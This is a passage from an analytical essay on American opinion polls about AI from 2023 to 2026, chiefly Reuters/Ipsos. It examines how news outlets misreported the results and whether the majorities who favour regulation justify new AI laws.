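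On this measure, opinion hardly changed between 2023 and 2026. The big change came earlier. In 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by only about two to one, so the first Reuters/Ipsos poll on AI, in May 2023, probably came too late to capture most of the increase in concern.

Opinion may have risen and fallen between Pew's surveys. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly improved for two years and then slipped from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, still above its level in 2023 and 2024. Quinnipiac University (2026), which interviews people by telephone, found a sharper decline over a similar period. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says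 AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier.

These surveys fit the Reuters/Ipsos results fairly well. Agreement that AI is bad for humanity fell between 2023 and 2025, while concern about the use of AI was higher in 2026 than in 2023. A slight easing followed by a renewed rise would explain both. The evidence for a continuous rise during 2026 is weaker. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's February–March survey, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 39% in June and July, a difference within sampling error.

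Roser (2026) compared five probability-sample surveys for Our World in Data in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in each, but the percentages depended heavily on the answers offered. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, and only 9% were mainly excited. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more good and more harm, and 34% expected more good. The Reuters/Ipsos question on society had a middle answer in March, which helps explain why only 36% gave a negative answer, compared with 55% in Quinnipiac's poll that month.

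Wording matters just as much for extreme risks. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 58% agreed in the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll that AI may risk the future of humankind. Concern may have grown over the year, but people can also be concerned about a danger without agreeing with a statement about it.

Polls on the speed of AI development came close to the Reuters/Ipsos result on a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published a few days before the Reuters story, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share who thought so at 64%, nine points more than the 55% who told Ipsos that a slowdown would be good. The two figures are compatible, since a person can think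 AI is moving too fast and still doubt that slowing it down would work, or worry about what other countries would do in the meantime.

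## How Reuters reported the polls and how they were used in debates on regulation

Most people learn of the Reuters/Ipsos results from news stories, which have room for only some of them. Reuters generally reported the percentages on AI accurately, but its headlines often went further than the poll questions justified, and its August 2025 story left out every result on regulation. Other outlets then introduced errors. Clear cases of politicians or campaigners relying on the polls are hard to find.

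### The August 2025 story beside the topline

On August 19, 2025, Lange and Alper reported the results of six of the 13 AI questions, starting with permanent job losses, followed by political chaos, military strikes, electricity use, AI companions and education. Their first sentence called Americans "deeply concerned" about jobs, although only 30% were very concerned. They balanced this by noting few signs of mass unemployment. It would also have helped to mention that the same survey found a similar level of concern about a recession.

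Ipsos asked about AI "being used to cause political chaos by our rivals". Lange and Alper left out "by our rivals" and described the result as a sign of unease about realistic AI videos, which the question did not mention. They went on to describe an AI-generated video of former president Barack Obama being arrested, which President Trump had posted in July. The video illustrates the result poorly, because 78% of Republicans were concerned and few of them are likely to have been thinking of Trump as a rival.

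The poll asked respondents whether they agreed that the government "should NOT use" AI to determine a target for military strikes. Lange and Alper wrote that 48% thought the government should "never" do this and that 24% thought it should allow it. "Never" is too strong, because the 48% includes the 19% of respondents who only somewhat agreed. "Allow" is easier to defend, because a person who rejects a ban presumably accepts some use. But most of the 24% only somewhat disagreed, and others may have been confused by the double negative of disagreeing with "should NOT". Lange and Alper also counted 28% as unsure, which combines the 26% who answered "don't know" with the 2% who skipped the question.

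The story left out seven questions: the three on AI's dangers to humanity, the one on AI as a source of companionship and all three on regulation. It did not report that most respondents favored regulation. It also gave no results by party, so it left out the agreement between Democrats and Republicans.

Six days later, Ipsos gave its press release the headline "Most Americans support government regulation of AI", shifting the focus to regulation after the survey had first made news about jobs. The release did not mention the 70% who opposed fewer restrictions. That result is better evidence than the two it did report because agreement bias could not have inflated it. Ipsos also wrote that a majority supported "government efforts to regulate AI", but the questions asked what the government should do, not what respondents thought of anything it was already doing.

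### Headlines and the questions behind them

Reuters' headlines tended to turn concern into fear and possibility into fact.

| Poll | Headline | Result behind it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI "threatens humanity's future" | 61% agreed that AI's effects "could be so harmful that it may risk the future of humankind" |
| August 2025 | Americans "fear AI permanently displacing workers" | 71% were concerned, including 30% who were very concerned |
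| June 2026 | Half "fear AI could put someone in their household out of work" | 53% were concerned, including 27% who were very concerned |
| September 2026 | AI firms "not doing enough to prevent disaster" | 73% worried that companies had not gone far enough to prevent "serious harm to society" |

The May 2023 headline differed most from the poll question. "Threatens" describes a present danger, whereas the question was about a possible one. The text was closer to the question, since Reuters wrote in the first sentence that AI "could" put humanity's future at risk. Reuters also gave more context in this story than in the one from August 2025. It reported that 32% of Evangelical Christians strongly agreed that AI presents risks to humanity, compared with 24% of other respondents. It also placed AI below crime and the economy among people's concerns, citing the 77% who supported more police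 funding and the 82% who were worried about a recession. Only the recession figure is a fair comparison, because the police figure measures support for a policy, not worry about a risk.

The August 2025 headline in the table comes from a copy of the story by Reuters (2025) on a Jamaican news site. Outlets that reprint Reuters stories can change the headline, and the conservative site The Daily Wire ran this Reuters story under the headline *Staggering Number Of Americans Fear AI Will Permanently Displace Workers*. Its copy also lacks the sentence about Trump's video of Obama. The Daily Wire may have cut that sentence or used an earlier version of the story.

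In September 2026, Lange wrote of "serious harm to society" in a story whose headline used the word "disaster". Large job losses or a wave of cyberattacks could count as serious harm without being a disaster on the scale of human extinction, which the story also discussed. Lange also wrote that most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, but gave no percentage.

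Reuters finally led a story with regulation in October 2026, after a six-day poll of registered voters that ended on October 5. According to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026), 57% thought the Trump administration had not taken AI risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quoted Reuters' opening sentence, which included the words "seriously enough", but its headline dropped "enough", again losing a qualification. The 57% may include many voters who believed the administration took the risks fairly seriously but should do more.

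### Errors in retelling

Two outlets made clear mistakes with the August 2025 poll. Davis (2025) described the sample as "U.S. workers" in the Entrepreneur magazine article *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs*, but Ipsos had interviewed adults in general, including retired people, students and others without a job. Davis also called workers "increasingly fearful", but Ipsos had no earlier result to compare with for the question on permanent job losses.

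Davis was more accurate than Reuters on another point, keeping the reference to rivals in the question on political chaos. The article also reported that 67% expected uncontrollable consequences, a result missing from the Reuters story. It appeared on August 19, before the Ipsos release, so more of the results must have been available that day, perhaps in a Reuters graphic or a longer version of the story.

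The other mistake was a false quotation in Quartz's *In the age of AI, most Americans fear for their jobs*, which put the words "too many people will lose their jobs" in quotation marks as though they came from the poll. The poll's phrase was "AI putting too many people out of work permanently". The false quotation leaves out "permanently", the most alarming part of the question, although Quartz mentioned permanence elsewhere in the article. The title is also a problem, because the poll did not ask people about their own jobs.

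More often, articles reported concern as belief. The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows* reported that 71% "believe AI could permanently wipe out too many jobs". Ticong (2025), in *71% of Americans Say AI Could ‘Put People Out of Work Permanently’*, made the same change for the technology site eWeek. The poll measured concern, so it does not show how many people held this belief. Ticong also wrote that most Americans saw AI as a threat to "their livelihood", again treating a question about the country as one about the respondent.

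The June 2026 poll asked about people's own households, and 53% were concerned that AI would cost them or someone they live with a job. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Half Of Americans Now Afraid They’ll Lose Their Jobs To AI* narrowed this in its title to people's own jobs, though its first sentence was correct. The 53% would include a retired man who worries about his wife's job.

Nearly all of these errors exaggerate how personal or certain respondents' worry was, so anyone using the polls in a political argument should take the figures from the topline.

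### Who has used the polls

Bills, hearings and think-tank papers that cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll on AI are hard to find. Some may well exist, because committee records and advocacy papers often mention polls in passing. The clearest example of a poll being used in the debate on regulation is in Reuters' own story of May 2023, which quoted Landon Klein, director of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research.

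Klein told Reuters it was "telling" that so many Americans worried about the negative effects of AI, and that public perception was "consistent with the need to take action". The poll supports the first point, since 68% were concerned about the increased use of AI. It supports the second only weakly, because worried people might want a pause, safety tests, help for displaced workers or nothing from the government. Klein was also commenting in a story about the poll, rather than choosing it as evidence in a campaign.

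Reuters stories often mention politicians alongside the poll results, which can make it seem that the politicians were responding to the polls. The May 2023 story quoted Senator Cory Booker as saying there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and mentioned that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for regulation. Both men spoke at the Capitol on Tuesday, the day before Reuters published the poll. In September 2026, Lange mentioned that Senator Bernie Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon had called for federal action on AI, but did not report that either had cited the poll.

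The October 2026 story included a response from a White House official. According to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, the official said the administration's priority was a thriving economy that gives workers more opportunities and limits short-term disruption. The official defended the administration's approach but did not address the public's wish for stricter rules.

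There is no clear example of the polls being used in the dispute over whether the federal government should limit state AI laws. The August 2025 results would be of little use there because the poll's statements referred only to "the government". Both supporters of a single national law and defenders of states' right to pass their own could cite the 68% who favored regulation for public safety.

The September poll is more relevant to the 2026 debate on slowing AI development, since 55% of respondents called a slowdown good. The companies called for a slowdown before the poll, so its results cannot have prompted those calls. Campaigners could cite the 55% as support for a slowdown in general, but it would not show support for a particular plan, such as a limit on computing power or a waiting period between models.

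### Whether these majorities justify regulation

The argument for regulation from public opinion is that most people in both parties want the government to regulate AI, the government has done little, and it should therefore act. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued along these lines in the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), saying that voters across the political spectrum were deeply concerned and that "we need AI legislation now". The evidence came from the institute's own polling, including an online survey of 2,830 likely voters, not from Reuters/Ipsos.

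The Reuters/Ipsos figures could support the same argument, and they have the advantage of coming from a news agency that isn't campaigning for a law. In the October 2026 poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation, according to International Business Times. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, also found that majorities in both parties and among independents wanted more regulation. Overall, two-thirds of Americans wanted more and 12% wanted less, and the share wanting more had risen six points since December 2025.

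#### How strongly people hold these views

One reply is that the worry may be widespread but shallow. In August 2025, only a third of respondents strongly agreed that the government should regulate AI for public safety. In May 2026, Ipsos asked which party had the better approach to 13 issues. On AI, 54% answered "don't know", compared with 22% to 31% on each of the other 12. About half of Democrats and half of Republicans could not say even that their own party was better. However, this may reflect the parties more than the public, since even a voter with firm views on AI would struggle to answer if neither party had a clear policy.

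Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported contrary evidence from a May 2026 Fox News poll. In that poll, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent. These are strong answers, but calling an issue urgent is easy, and people can say the same about many issues.

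Support for regulation has also stayed steady across different questions and more than a year of polls, which would be surprising if people were answering almost at random. Individuals may still have changed their minds, with switches in each direction cancelling out. To find out, Ipsos would have to interview the same panel members again, or offer them counterarguments and see how many change their minds.

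#### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

Reuters/Ipsos polls have not directly measured how AI ranks against other issues. The May 2026 poll asked for the most important problem facing the country, and 21% chose the economy, unemployment and jobs, 12% threats to democratic values and 10% corruption. AI was not on the list, so people who considered it the most important problem had to choose "other", as 8% of all respondents did, or a related answer. For example, someone afraid of losing work to AI might have chosen the economy.

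The October 2026 poll compared AI only with other threats to American workers. AI came first: 84% of registered voters saw it as a threat, compared with 74% for competition from foreign workers, 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. Voters could name all four, and the figures do not show which mattered most to them or whether any would affect their vote.

Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritize AI, but still ranked it below issues such as inflation. 商傳媒 reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Reuters that AI was important but was not, and should not be, most Americans' top concern.

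A low ranking for AI among the country's most important problems weakens the prediction that voters will punish politicians who do nothing about it, but it is a poor argument against regulation. Few voters would name aviation safety as the most important problem, but most would still want the government to inspect aircraft.

#### What the questions leave out

The most serious objection is that the pollsters asked the main regulation questions without mentioning any drawbacks or a particular law. In Reuters' May 2023 story, the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun accepted that the public's worries were legitimate but thought the debate left out the reasons for building AI, such as a better quality of life. One possible drawback of regulation is losing some of those benefits.

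The September 2026 poll partly addresses this objection, because 73% of respondents prioritized safe development over staying ahead of other countries. But international competition is a distant concern for most people, so a question about a more personal sacrifice would be a harder test.

Support for regulation in general also doesn't show who people think should regulate AI, or how. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* made this point about a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, in which 52% wanted the federal government rather than the states to take the lead. The survey did not establish whether people wanted licenses for AI companies, new liability rules or something else. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry to regulate AI, which suggests that they did not simply want government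 control.

Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that a vast majority favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks. But the October Reuters/Ipsos poll shows that the parties can agree less on a specific measure than on regulation in general. 商傳媒 reported that 56% of voters supported limits on building data centers, including 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans. The gap between the parties was 26 points, compared with 19 on stricter regulation in general, which most Republicans supported.

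Data centers are an unusual case, since they raise local questions about noise and electricity bills that a safety test for AI models would not. Still, legislators who cite majorities from general questions about AI cannot assume that the same people will support their bill. To measure that support, they would need a poll that describes the bill and its likely costs.
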